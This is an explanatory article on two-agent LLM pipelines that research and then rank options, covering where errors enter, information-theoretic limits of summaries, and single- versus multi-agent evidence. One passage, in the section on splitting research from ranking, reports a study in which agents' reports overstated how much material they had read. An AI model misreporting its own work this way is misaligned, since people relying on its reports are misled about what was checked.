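# Two-agent LLM pipelines that research and then rank options: how errors spread and how to audit them

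## How the two-agent pipeline works

A two-agent ranking pipeline uses two large language models to rank options. The researcher agent searches for sources, reads them and writes a summary. The ranking agent then orders the options based on that summary, often without opening any of the sources. This arrangement suits choices that depend on facts scattered across many documents, such as which supplier to buy from, whom to interview for a job or which company to take on as a partner. In *Open Deep Research* (2025), LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, describes a configurable research agent and gives "the top 20 candidates for this role" as a typical request, one that usually needs an open-ended search followed by synthesis and ranking.

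Splitting the job this way keeps the ranking agent's input short, but if the summary contains a mistake, the ranking agent may have nothing to check it against.

### What an agent is

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions memory, web browsers and a computer interface, and calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop. In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request, such as a search query. Ordinary code carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another request or stops.

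An agent can use another agent in place of a tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes delegating tasks to other agents in its definition of an AI agent. In its simplest form, delegation is little more than sending a request as text and receiving an answer as text.

A model's context is the text in its input at a given moment. Apart from what it learned in training, this is the only information the model can use. The context has a maximum length, and models tend to perform worse as it fills up, which *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) calls context rot.

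### One run, from question to ranking

A fictional buyer needs pumps for a factory and is considering three suppliers, A, B and C. The buyer weights reliability at 0.5, cost at 0.3 and delivery at 0.2.

The researcher agent begins by searching. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces this stage to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets, so the agent has to fetch a page to read it in full. At every step the model chooses its next action based on the question and everything it has done and found so far. The agent therefore does a good deal of selecting before it reads any page, and it may never fetch one with a dull snippet. The model also decides when it has enough to stop, and it may stop too early.

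For supplier A, for example, the agent fetches web pages from a distributor's catalogue, a trade directory and a blog, all of which report good reliability. All three repeat a single claim by the manufacturer that the pumps should run for five years without major repairs under suitable conditions. "Should" and "under suitable conditions" are hedges, and the manufacturer is not a neutral source.

Once it has stopped searching, the researcher agent writes its summary. In LangChain's system this takes a separate call to the model, which answers the question in detail, cites the helpful sources and leaves behind the raw pages, the failed tool calls and the irrelevant sites. He and colleagues describe the general pattern as a "compressor" that turns a long input X into a shorter text Z, from which a "predictor" produces the answer Y:

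X → Z → Y

There is no arrow that runs directly from X to Y. Whatever Z leaves out, the predictor has to guess or do without.

Code then copies the summary into the ranking agent's context, next to the buyer's criteria and weights. This is the handoff, the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. The ranking agent scores each supplier out of 10 on each criterion (a high score for cost means a low price), multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

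| Supplier | Reliability (0.5) | Cost (0.3) | Delivery (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.1 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 8 | 6.8 |

A ranks first, 0.1 points ahead of B. This gap is the ranking margin, the difference in score that an error must exceed to reverse the order of two options. Reliability counts for half of the total, so B overtakes A if A's true reliability score is more than 0.2 points below the 8 in the table, which is based on the manufacturer's statement. If the true score is 7, A's total is 6.7 and it falls from first place to last.

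An error of the same size elsewhere might not change the buyer's choice. Raising C's cost score from 9 to a perfect 10 would bring C to 7.1, still behind A. So counting the errors in a summary gives only a rough idea of the damage, which also depends on which score each error affects, how heavily that score is weighted and how close the other options are.

The task is realistic. *One for All* (2025) tested language models on supplier evaluation with two levels of weights. Delivery status counted for 26.22% of the result, and early delivery counted for 47.29% of delivery status, or 12.40% of the result. The models it tested are long out of date, but companies still use scorecards like this, and a ranking agent that fills one in has to convert prose into numbers many times.

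### What the ranking agent receives

In the strictest design, the ranking agent receives only its instructions, the criteria and weights, the names of the options and the summary. It does not receive the pages, the search queries, the results that the researcher agent passed over or any notes the researcher made. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes this kind of boundary. When one agent starts another, called a subagent, the subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the parent agent.

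This makes omissions from the summary hard to interpret. If the summary doesn't mention recalls of B's pumps, the ranking agent cannot determine whether the researcher agent searched for recalls and found none or never searched.

Information can also go missing in the other direction, when the ranking agent requests the research. According to Anthropic, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation and receives only the text of the request from the parent. If the buyer mentioned that the pumps will move salt water but the request omits this, the researcher agent may gather good evidence about reliability in fresh water instead.

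Other designs give the agent that writes the final text limited access to information about the sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems that write research reports and finds the same basic roles in each: a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator can also retrieve a list of source titles and addresses. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator cannot search, but it can request a digest of a single page if it knows the address. Neither feature comes close to reading the sources, and a title reveals little while an unopened link provides no evidence.

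Two of the three systems also use a smaller, cheaper model to read the sources and a stronger one for the final step, so the most capable model in the pipeline is the furthest from the sources. In AI-Q, for example, Nemotron Nano 30B writes the research notes and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes the report.

Some systems use more than two agents but divide the work in much the same way. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a lead agent that splits up the question, search agents that each summarise the evidence for one part, and a consolidation agent that removes repetition and resolves conflicts between findings. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents extract snippets with citations, aggregators turn these into mini-reports, and a writer combines them. Microsoft's Researcher has two modes that divide the roles differently, according to the company's blog post *Introducing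 multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In one mode, a model searches and drafts, and a model from another company reviews the draft. In the other, two models write complete reports and a judge model compares them.

*PartnerMAS* (2025) is the closest match to the pump example. Its specialist agents assess firms as possible business partners, and a supervisor agent combines their assessments into a shortlist. Most of the other systems write reports, so most of the available measurements concern reports and apply to rankings only with some caution. Although a report writer and a ranking agent occupy the same position in the chain, a false sentence damages a report wherever it appears, while a wrong score changes a ranking only if the error exceeds the margin between options.

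### Where errors enter

If the pipeline ranks an option first when it belongs last, the error may have come from the sources, the summary, the handoff or the ranking, and each needs a different fix.

The manufacturer's statement may be too optimistic. The researcher agent can then report it accurately, including its hedges, and still leave the buyer with a false impression. Such a summary is faithful, which means that the agent's input supports it, whether or not the input is true. Three pages that copy the same statement make the problem worse because they look like three confirmations. Agents also choose poor sources. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that the company's early research agents preferred content farms, sites designed to rank high in search engines, to authoritative documents lower in the results. Adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

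With the same three pages in its context, the researcher agent may instead write that three sources confirm five years without major repairs. The error is then in the summary, which drops the hedges and claims support that does not exist. When He et al. analyzed the errors of their compressor models, the summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of cases, contained no answer in 33.3%, and lacked details that the answer required in 30.4%. Nearly two thirds of the errors were therefore omissions, which leave no false sentence for a later agent to catch. Those experiments used small open models of an earlier generation, so the proportions may well differ for current ones.

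A summary can also be correct when the researcher agent writes it but become unusable by the time it is read. Software may cut it off at a length limit. References may stop working. In MS-Agent, the third system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, agents cite internal notes by an identifier, and some of these identifiers end up in the final report, where they mean nothing to a reader. Less obviously, *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a message can carry all the information that determines the right action and still not be usable by the model that receives it. For instance, the summary might give A's failures per thousand operating hours and B's per year of continuous use. An agent that skips the simple conversion will compare the wrong numbers.

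The ranking agent may get the order wrong even when it has everything it needs in usable form. It may overlook the hedge and give A an 8, apply the weights carelessly or make a mistake in the addition. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates these failures from information lost between agents by auditing the messages and running controls in which the agents have full information. If an agent still errs in these controls, lost information cannot be the whole explanation. The paper also found that models sometimes had difficulty using complete messages. Ranking errors are still hard to separate from handoff errors, because an awkward message and a weak ranking agent can produce the same wrong score.

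An early error can also pass unchanged through every later stage. In one case that Hirsch and colleagues traced, a search tool's answer included a claim that a US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases. The claim was not in any of the retrieved pages, but the researcher agent repeated it and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note accurately, so comparing the summary with the note would not have revealed the error. The claim reached the final report with citations that looked sound.

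### Three views on design

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that a network of agents that brings in no new information cannot beat an ideal decision-maker with the same evidence. This favors giving one model both the sources and the decision. Work by He and colleagues supports splitting the job, because single models handle very long inputs poorly and a good compressor can pass on what the predictor needs. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, want every key claim to link to the specific evidence behind it. In a two-agent pipeline, that means keeping the split but passing labelled claims instead of plain prose.

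Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can answer. One is whether errors grow as they move along the chain or checks stop them. Another is whether the ranking agent detects when a summary is wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents often adopt false claims from a delegated reading report. Experiments can also test whether a "should" in the source is still reflected in the score, and whether a separate ranking step adds anything that the researcher agent could not have supplied itself.

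## The case for giving one model both the sources and the decision

An ideal reader of the sources can do anything that an ideal reader of a summary can do. Suppose a ranking agent reads a summary and uses some procedure to put the three pump suppliers in order. A model with the original pages could write the same summary, apply the same procedure and arrive at the same order. It could also do better, because it could return to the manufacturer's page and notice the "should". A reader with only the summary can't match the model with the sources when the summary leaves out something that matters.

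### Why a summary cannot add information

Information theory has a standard form of this argument, the data processing inequality. Let T stand for the truth that the buyer wants to know (say, which supplier's pumps will last longest), X for the pages and Z for the summary. If the researcher agent writes the summary from the pages alone, the three form a chain:

T → X → Z

It follows that

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X)

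where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other on average. The two sides are equal if the summary keeps everything in the pages that bears on T. So a one-page summary of two hundred pages may lose nothing, but it can't hold more information about the pumps than the pages did.

The inequality depends on the condition "from the pages alone". A researcher agent may add a fact from its training, such as a recall of B's pumps, and a ranking agent with its own search tool may find a fourth source. The inequality still holds if X includes the extra evidence, but a fair comparison must then give that evidence to the single model too. In Ao and colleagues' theorem, the central decision-maker sees every outside signal that reaches any agent in the network. They also draw the corollary that an agent that only rereads the message cannot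 improve on the best decision the message allows, whereas a test or an outside source can. An ideal reasoner would already make that best decision, so adding a reviewer that never opens the sources would not help.

Mutual information is an average, but a buyer cares about decisions, which the statistician David Blackwell addressed directly in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). In his sense, an experiment is any procedure that yields a signal about an unknown state of the world, so reading the pages and reading the summary are two experiments. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, its user can achieve any expected loss that the other's user can. A "garbling" is a signal made by discarding or scrambling part of another signal. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses the imitation argument to show that a garbling never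 allows a lower expected loss than the original.

The converse is also true. If one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem, the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. A summary that loses relevant information is therefore worse for some buyer, though perhaps not for the one who asked for it.

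QuantEcon's numerical example applies well to the pumps. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better supplier. When A is better, the pages point to A with probability 0.6, are inconclusive with probability 0.3 and point to B with probability 0.1. When B is better, the 0.6 and 0.1 swap. A researcher agent that always names a winner names the supplier the pages point to, or picks one by coin toss if they are inconclusive. Someone who reads pages that point to A can justify a probability of 0.86 that A is better, and someone who reads inconclusive pages stays at 0.5. Someone who reads only a summary that names A can justify 0.75, because the agent may have picked A by coin toss.

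If the buyer has to choose immediately, both readers pick the better supplier 75% of the time. The reader of the pages does better when the buyer can order a trial pump first. A wrong choice costs 1, and a trial, which shows which supplier is better, costs 0.3. The reader of the pages orders a trial when the pages are inconclusive, and its costs average 0.19. The reader of the summary faces the same 25% risk of a wrong choice every time, so it never orders a trial, because that would cost more than its expected loss of 0.25.

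### What a handoff costs

Neither result gives the size of the loss. Ao and colleagues supply it for agents that report probabilities instead of bare choices. Their theorem applies to proper scoring rules, which are ways of grading a forecast that give a forecaster no reason to misstate its beliefs. Let p_X be the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after reading the sources, and p_Z the probabilities it would hold after reading the summary. Let V be the lowest expected loss it can achieve in each case. Then

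V(Z) − V(X) = E[D(p_X, p_Z)]

where D is a measure of distance that depends on the scoring rule and E is the average over all cases. The cost of the handoff is exactly the average distance by which it moves the final probabilities.

Under log loss, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome. The distance is then

D = Σ p_X ln(p_X / p_Z)

and its average equals I(T; X | Z), the information about the truth that remains in the sources for someone who has already read the summary. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, the distance is simpler:

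D = Σ (p_X − p_Z)²

Suppose that the sources justify a probability of 0.9 that A is better than B in half of cases and 0.6 in the other half, but the summary contains only "A looks better" in both. The ranking agent can't distinguish the strong cases from the weak ones, so its best estimate is the average, 0.75. In the strong cases, this makes the probability for A 0.15 too low and the probability for B 0.15 too high. In the weak cases, the errors are reversed. The handoff therefore raises the expected Brier score by 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 in both kinds of case. It raises the expected log loss by about 0.063 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), averaged over all cases.

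The top choice never changes, though. A leads at 0.9, at 0.6 and at 0.75, so a buyer who only wants the name of the best supplier loses nothing. But if the sources in the weak cases support A at only 0.3 and the researcher agent still writes "A looks better", the ranking agent settles on 0.6, picks A every time and is right in 60% of cases. A reader of the sources would switch to B in the weak half of the cases and be right in 80% overall. The Brier penalty rises to 0.18, but this buyer is worse off because the summary doesn't show whether support for A is above or below 0.5 in each case.

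For a chain of agents, the log-loss costs add up. If Z₁ is the first summary, Z₂ the text that the next agent makes from it and so on up to Z_L, then

V(Z_L) − V(X) = I(T; X | Z₁) + I(T; Z₁ | Z₂) + … + I(T; Z_L₋₁ | Z_L)

No term is negative, so a later agent cannot recover what an earlier one lost unless it has new evidence. In the 0.9 and 0.6 cases, suppose that the sources favour B as often as A, with the same two strengths, and that a second agent turns "A looks better" into "both suppliers have their merits". The first handoff loses 0.063 nats. The second moves the ranking agent's probability from 0.75 back to 0.5 and loses another 0.131. The total loss of 0.194 nats is the same as if the chain had gone from the sources to the final sentence in one step.

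The number of agents is a poor way to judge a design, partly because a term can be zero. Ao and colleagues point out that a longer chain need not be worse than a shorter one if the extra agent preserves the probabilities, and that one bad summary can do more harm than several careful ones.

The log-loss formula made accurate predictions in a controlled test. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* describes nine versions of a task in which two agents each saw a noisy sensor reading and half of a code that was informative only when the halves were combined. The researchers could calculate in advance how much information the agents would lose by passing on probabilities instead of the facts. With Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, the observed penalty was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in all nine versions. Nobody can do this calculation for a prose summary of forty web pages, because it requires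 knowing what an ideal reasoner would have concluded from those pages.

### The relay experiment, and what the last agent saw

Ao and colleagues also ran relays of real models on 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in academic subjects. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly. A relay of two copies scored 41.2%, three scored 43.5%, and five scored 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, accuracy fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for three.

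These drops are enormous, but the paper's appendix makes them much less surprising. The first agent saw the question and its four options. It was told to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, and not to answer it. Every later agent saw only the previous agent's text. The last agent therefore had to pick a letter without the question and, unless an earlier agent had copied them out, without the options.

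The researchers chose this restriction so that any change in accuracy would come from the relayed text. The experiment therefore clearly shows that later agents can't recover what a message leaves out, but its 41.2% figure can't be used to estimate what an ordinary ranking pipeline loses. The ranking agent in the pump example has the options and the criteria, and it receives a summary written to help it decide. The closest equivalent of the MMLU relay would give that agent an essay on why choosing pumps is difficult, then ask it to pick A, B or C.

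Accuracy was much higher when three agents passed along four probabilities instead of prose. The probability relay ran on only 50 of the questions and scored 75.2%. The prose relay scored 58.1% on those 50 and 43.5% overall, so the fair gap is about 17 points. That gap reflects both the change in format and a change in instructions, because the first agent in the probability relay had to commit itself on the answer, which the first agent in the prose relay was forbidden to do. The probability relay still fell short of the single agent's 90.7%, but some of that shortfall may have nothing to do with the handoffs. The single agent reasoned step by step before answering, while the first agent in the probability relay had to output four numbers and nothing else.

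A comparison across questions gives better support for the theorem. The researchers used the model's token probabilities as a rough stand-in for its beliefs and measured how far each relay shifted them. Accuracy tended to fall more on questions with larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.72 for three agents and 0.44 for five.

A tool is useful when it supplies facts that the model lacks. In another test, a single agent answering questions about 200 fictional entities scored 24.3% from memory and 82.7% with a lookup tool. On the MMLU questions, the single agent scored 87.2% with access to Wikipedia, which did not help.

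Having researcher agents pass probabilities instead of prose may still leave out information the decision needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* describes a task in which one agent had the specifications of an order, another had those of the product, and the goal was to determine whether they matched. Combining the two agents' probabilities by formula gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while a model that received the specifications themselves got all 60 right. Each agent's probability was accurate given the information it had, but neither could reflect how the two sets of specifications fit together. Similarly, if a researcher agent hasn't been told that the pumps will move salt water, it can report a 0.9 probability that A is better that is accurate given its information but of little use to a buyer who will pump salt water.

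### Comparisons with equal budgets

A fairer test lets every agent see the question and gives each system the same amount of computation. Computation should be equal because several agents usually generate far more text than one, and extra reasoning helps a single model too. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave each system the same cap on "thinking tokens", the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning, not counting its instructions and final answer. They used questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require combining several facts.

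Their main multi-agent system is sequential. A planner splits the question into steps, a worker handles each step and passes its result forward, and an aggregator writes the answer. Unlike the agents in the MMLU relay, every worker receives the original question, the whole plan and the earlier results. Tran and Kiela also tested four other designs. In one, agents with different roles work in parallel. In another, two agents answer and criticise each other's answers, then a judge chooses between them. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5) and both datasets.

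| Thinking-token cap | One model | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.365 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.423 | 0.420 |

The single model is more accurate at caps of 500 tokens and above. It loses at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither kind of system can reason usefully in so few tokens. Its lead over the sequential design settles at about four points. Its lead over debate and parallel roles nearly vanishes at the highest caps, although those systems also used more of the tokens they were allowed. With a cap of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, for example, Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 alone and about 4,100 in a debate, and the debate was still less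 accurate.

There are exceptions. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 5,000, debate scored 0.470 against 0.419 for the single model, though prompting the single model to think longer raised its score to 0.455. On FRAMES with the same model and a cap of 10,000, a judge choosing among several independent answers scored 0.719 against 0.692. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because the model can overshoot or undershoot Google's budget setting.

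Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single model was right on 124, and only the sequential system was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single model made the same kind of error in 9 of the 72. So keeping everything in one context reduces the loss of correct answers between reasoning and final answer but doesn't prevent it.

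For research-and-rank pipelines, the main limitation is that the published prompts contain the question but no source documents. The models divided up a chain of reasoning about facts they already knew. None of them had to read long documents, which is the job people usually build a separate researcher agent to do.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies and found a similar pattern. Multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that could sample several answers or had a matched budget. They were less accurate on average in eight studies and more accurate in one. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat one run of a single model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single model could take a vote over several runs. The nine studies apparently include Tran and Kiela's, so the audit is not fully independent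 confirmation of their result. Many of the systems are also debates between agents that share the same evidence, where, according to the theory, communication can add the least.

### Cognition's argument from practice

Engineers have reached a similar position without the mathematics. Yan (2025) made the case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, published in June 2025 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Yan's two principles were that agents should share their full traces, not just individual messages, and that every action carries implicit decisions that may conflict with another agent's. In Yan's example, two agents build a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One misreads its task and makes a background in the style of Super Mario, the other makes a bird that doesn't move properly, and a third has to combine the two. Giving both agents the original request doesn't fully solve the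 problem, because neither can see the choices the other makes while working. Yan's default was a single agent doing the task in one continuous context.

The second principle applies to research as much as to code. An agent researching "reliability" has to decide whether that means failures per year, warranty claims or customer reviews. It may use warranty claims for supplier A and reviews for supplier B because those were the pages it found. A summary that calls both suppliers "reliable" hides that decision, and the ranking agent then compares two scores that measure different things. An agent with the full trace could at least see the mismatch. This adds to the data processing argument by showing that summaries are especially likely to omit choices their writers didn't notice making.

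Yan's 2025 post allowed for some multi-agent designs, though it is often cited as rejecting them all. Yan conceded that very long tasks overflow a model's context and suggested using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions, but warned that this was "hard to get right". The post also described a coding agent that hands well-defined questions to subagents to keep its own context short.

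Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs now worked in Cognition's products. Yan narrowed the rule: many agents may contribute intelligence, but only one should make changes. This allows search subagents that only read, which Yan regards as closer to tools than to collaborators. A researcher agent that gathers facts for a ranking agent fits this description if it leaves the judgments to the ranking agent. However, when a cheaper model consults a stronger one, Cognition gives the stronger model a copy of the full context, because a selection may leave out something it needs.

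Cognition has one agent review another's code, and by the company's own count the reviewer catches an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that this works best when the reviewer starts with none of the coder's context, which goes against the earlier principle of sharing everything. Yan's explanation is that a fresh reader questions things the coder took for granted, and that models make worse decisions as their contexts grow.

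### Ideal reasoners and real models

That explanation is also the main reply to the theorems. These compare what an ideal reasoner could do with the sources to what it could do with the summary, and no language model is an ideal reasoner. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who proves a version of the no-gain result, notes that it doesn't show which system performs better at equal cost. A real model can get more out of the same evidence by using more computation, and passing messages between agents is one way to do that.

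Tran and Kiela state the reply formally. Let X′ be the part of the sources that the model actually uses. The data processing inequality guarantees that I(T; X) ≥ I(T; Z), but not that I(T; X′) ≥ I(T; Z). A model that uses its context badly enough can therefore get more information from a good summary than from the full text, even though the full text contains everything in the summary.

They tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue by corrupting the models' reasoning text. When they masked 30% of the words or replaced them at random, the single model stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential system won. When they deleted words instead, the sequential system did not overtake the single model at the heaviest level, and when they inserted irrelevant sentences, the single model led at every level. Inserting irrelevant sentences is the closest of these tests to giving a model many half-useful web pages,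 so the result mildly supports using one model. But the comparison is loose, because the corruption affected the models' own reasoning and not any source documents.

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* comes closer to measuring the trade-off. It treats the extra errors that a model makes because of the text it has to process as a kind of tax. A short message then beats the full context when

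tax saved > information omitted + loss of usability

where the last term covers cases in which the model finds the message harder to use than the original, and is negative when the message is easier. The data processing inequality concerns only the omitted information. For an ideal reasoner the other two terms are zero, and the full context can't lose.

Real models can perform much worse when given the full context. On ContextBench, a set of coding tasks in which an agent must choose the right file and the right next action, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) scored 0.633 with only its local view of the task. Adding the full context cut this to 0.294, while adding a message of at most 128 tokens instead raised it to 0.775. Much of that gain came from using a much larger model to write the message. When the small model wrote the messages too, it scored 0.565, well above its score with the full context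 but below its score with no message. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger model though no longer a current one, improved from 0.600 to 0.777 with the full context. It still did best, at 0.853, with a short message from another copy of itself.

This last result is the hardest to reconcile with the one-model view, because the same model reads and writes and the message contains nothing that the full context lacks. But it doesn't hold for every task. On ToolSandbox, which tests the use of software tools, the small model scored 0.903 with the full context and 0.653 with the larger model's message, while GPT-5.4 was almost perfect with either. Whether a summary helps depends on the model, the task and the form of the message, so a team would have to test the effect on its own rankings.

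The imitation argument still partly applies to real models. A single model can take notes on the sources, rank the options from those notes and return to a source when two options are close. This gives it most of the benefit of working from a short text without making that text its only evidence. The arrangement stops working when there are more sources than one model can read. A team of researcher agents may then cover pages that the single model would not open. If so, the two systems have different evidence, and the theorems don't establish which should perform better.

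## The case for splitting research from ranking

People who favour splitting research from ranking start with the limits of a model's context. A dozen web pages about three pump suppliers fit into one model's context, but a thousand pages about sixty suppliers don't, so something has to select what the ranking agent will see. They add that models lose accuracy well before their context is full, that several agents can read in parallel, and that reading is easy enough to leave to cheap models. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which presents a research agent built around delegation, calls information gathering "token-expensive but cognitively shallow", because an agent may need many steps to find a single fact. On this view, a summary might leave out something an ideal reader could use, but a real model gains more from a short, relevant input than it loses.

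### Accuracy on long inputs

Models still handle long inputs worse than short ones, though how much worse depends on the model and the task. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). Raising the range's upper limit from 128,000 tokens to 1 million lowered overall scores by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 with its reasoning switched off lost 60.5%. Scores fell most for finding passages and answering questions, which are a researcher agent's main work. GPT-5.2's score for question answering fell from 74.9 to 30.5. Some of these losses may come from missing text rather than poor reading, because the test cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's limit.

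Accuracy can fall at much shorter lengths too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents don't mention. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. In a ranking, an invented delivery time is worse than a blank because it gets scored as if it were real.

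Newer models have largely solved the simplest part of the problem, which is recalling facts from a long context. In *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recalled facts from 512,000 tokens almost perfectly, but did far worse when they had to track a long series of changes or infer a pattern from many examples. On several of these tasks, they were no better than a naive baseline. In one of the pattern tasks, the model sees how a conference official ranked past papers, given their reviews, and has to rank new papers as that official would.

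This result is more encouraging about recall than that of Huang and colleagues, who tested older models at up to twice the length. If it holds, a single model may well find supplier A's warranty terms among hundreds of pages. The stronger reason for splitting would then be that weighing evidence in a long context is harder than finding it.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system is the best-known defence of splitting. It describes search as essentially compression. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, which the system truncates beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts subagents, reads their condensed findings and decides whether to start more.

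With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, this system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The 90.2% is hard to interpret because Anthropic published no underlying scores and attributes the advantage of multi-agent systems mainly to their using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Tran and Kiela's comparisons at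 equal token budgets suggest that much of such a gain could disappear if the single agent used as many tokens. But a single agent can't always do that, because its context fills up. Separate contexts let a system use more tokens than one context can hold, which matters in the board-member example but hardly at all when there are three suppliers and a dozen pages.

The speed gain also has more than one cause. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running three to five subagents in parallel and having each make three or more tool calls at once. A single agent can also make parallel tool calls. The lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

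Splitting may lead agents to read more of the material, a benefit that has little to do with context limits. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed collections of files. Subagents were required in half the runs and prohibited in the other half. All six models read more of the material and reported more of the planted items when they had to use subagents. When a review was incomplete, however, its report often still gave a misleading impression of how much the agent had read. A ranking agent that receives such a report will assume that information missing from it was also missing from the files, when the research agent may not have read the files that contained it.

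Anthropic also explains how it limits information loss between agents. Its lead agent used to send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated work on 2025 supply chains. Each brief now gives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. A separate citation agent searches the documents for the passage behind each claim in the finished report. Subagents can also save their full output to files and pass the lead agent a reference, which avoids what the company calls a "game of telephone".

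Saved files would be especially useful in a ranking pipeline, because the ranking agent could open the notes on two suppliers with nearly equal scores. The notes help only if they point to evidence. *SearchSwarm* requires subagents to cite their sources because the main agent can't observe their work and, without citations, can't distinguish a supported conclusion from a hallucination.

### Where a larger model helps most

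If two models share the work, a team has to decide which job gets the better one. To test this, He and colleagues varied the compressor and the predictor separately. They told each compressor to summarise the parts of a document relevant to a question, without answering it. The compressors were small open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The predictors, which answered the questions, included Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another model marked the answers.

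Two of the datasets are the most relevant to research. LongHealth contains the records of 20 fictional patients, with 20 questions about each. FinanceBench contains questions about company filings.

| | LongHealth | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Text the compressor read | One patient's record, about 5,100 to 6,800 words | 21,500 tokens centred on the evidence |
| Compressors of 7–8B against 1–1.5B | Up to 3.1 times as accurate | Up to 2.6 times as accurate |
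| Compressors of 7–8B against GPT-4o reading the text itself | 4 points higher | 97% of its accuracy |
| Gain from raising the predictor from 70B to 405B | At most 12% | At most 1% |

Within the Qwen family, moving from the smallest compressor to the 7B one raised accuracy on LongHealth by about 60%. The computation per summary rose by only 1.3%, because the 7B model wrote much shorter summaries.

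He et al. conclude that developers should put their computing power into the compressor. But their comparison favours that conclusion, because it compares an upgrade from a very weak compressor with an upgrade from a predictor that was already good. Accuracy also improved as the predictor grew from 1B to somewhere between 8B and 70B parameters, and only then levelled off. The data show that a poor summary limits every later step, but not that the researcher agent should always be the better model.

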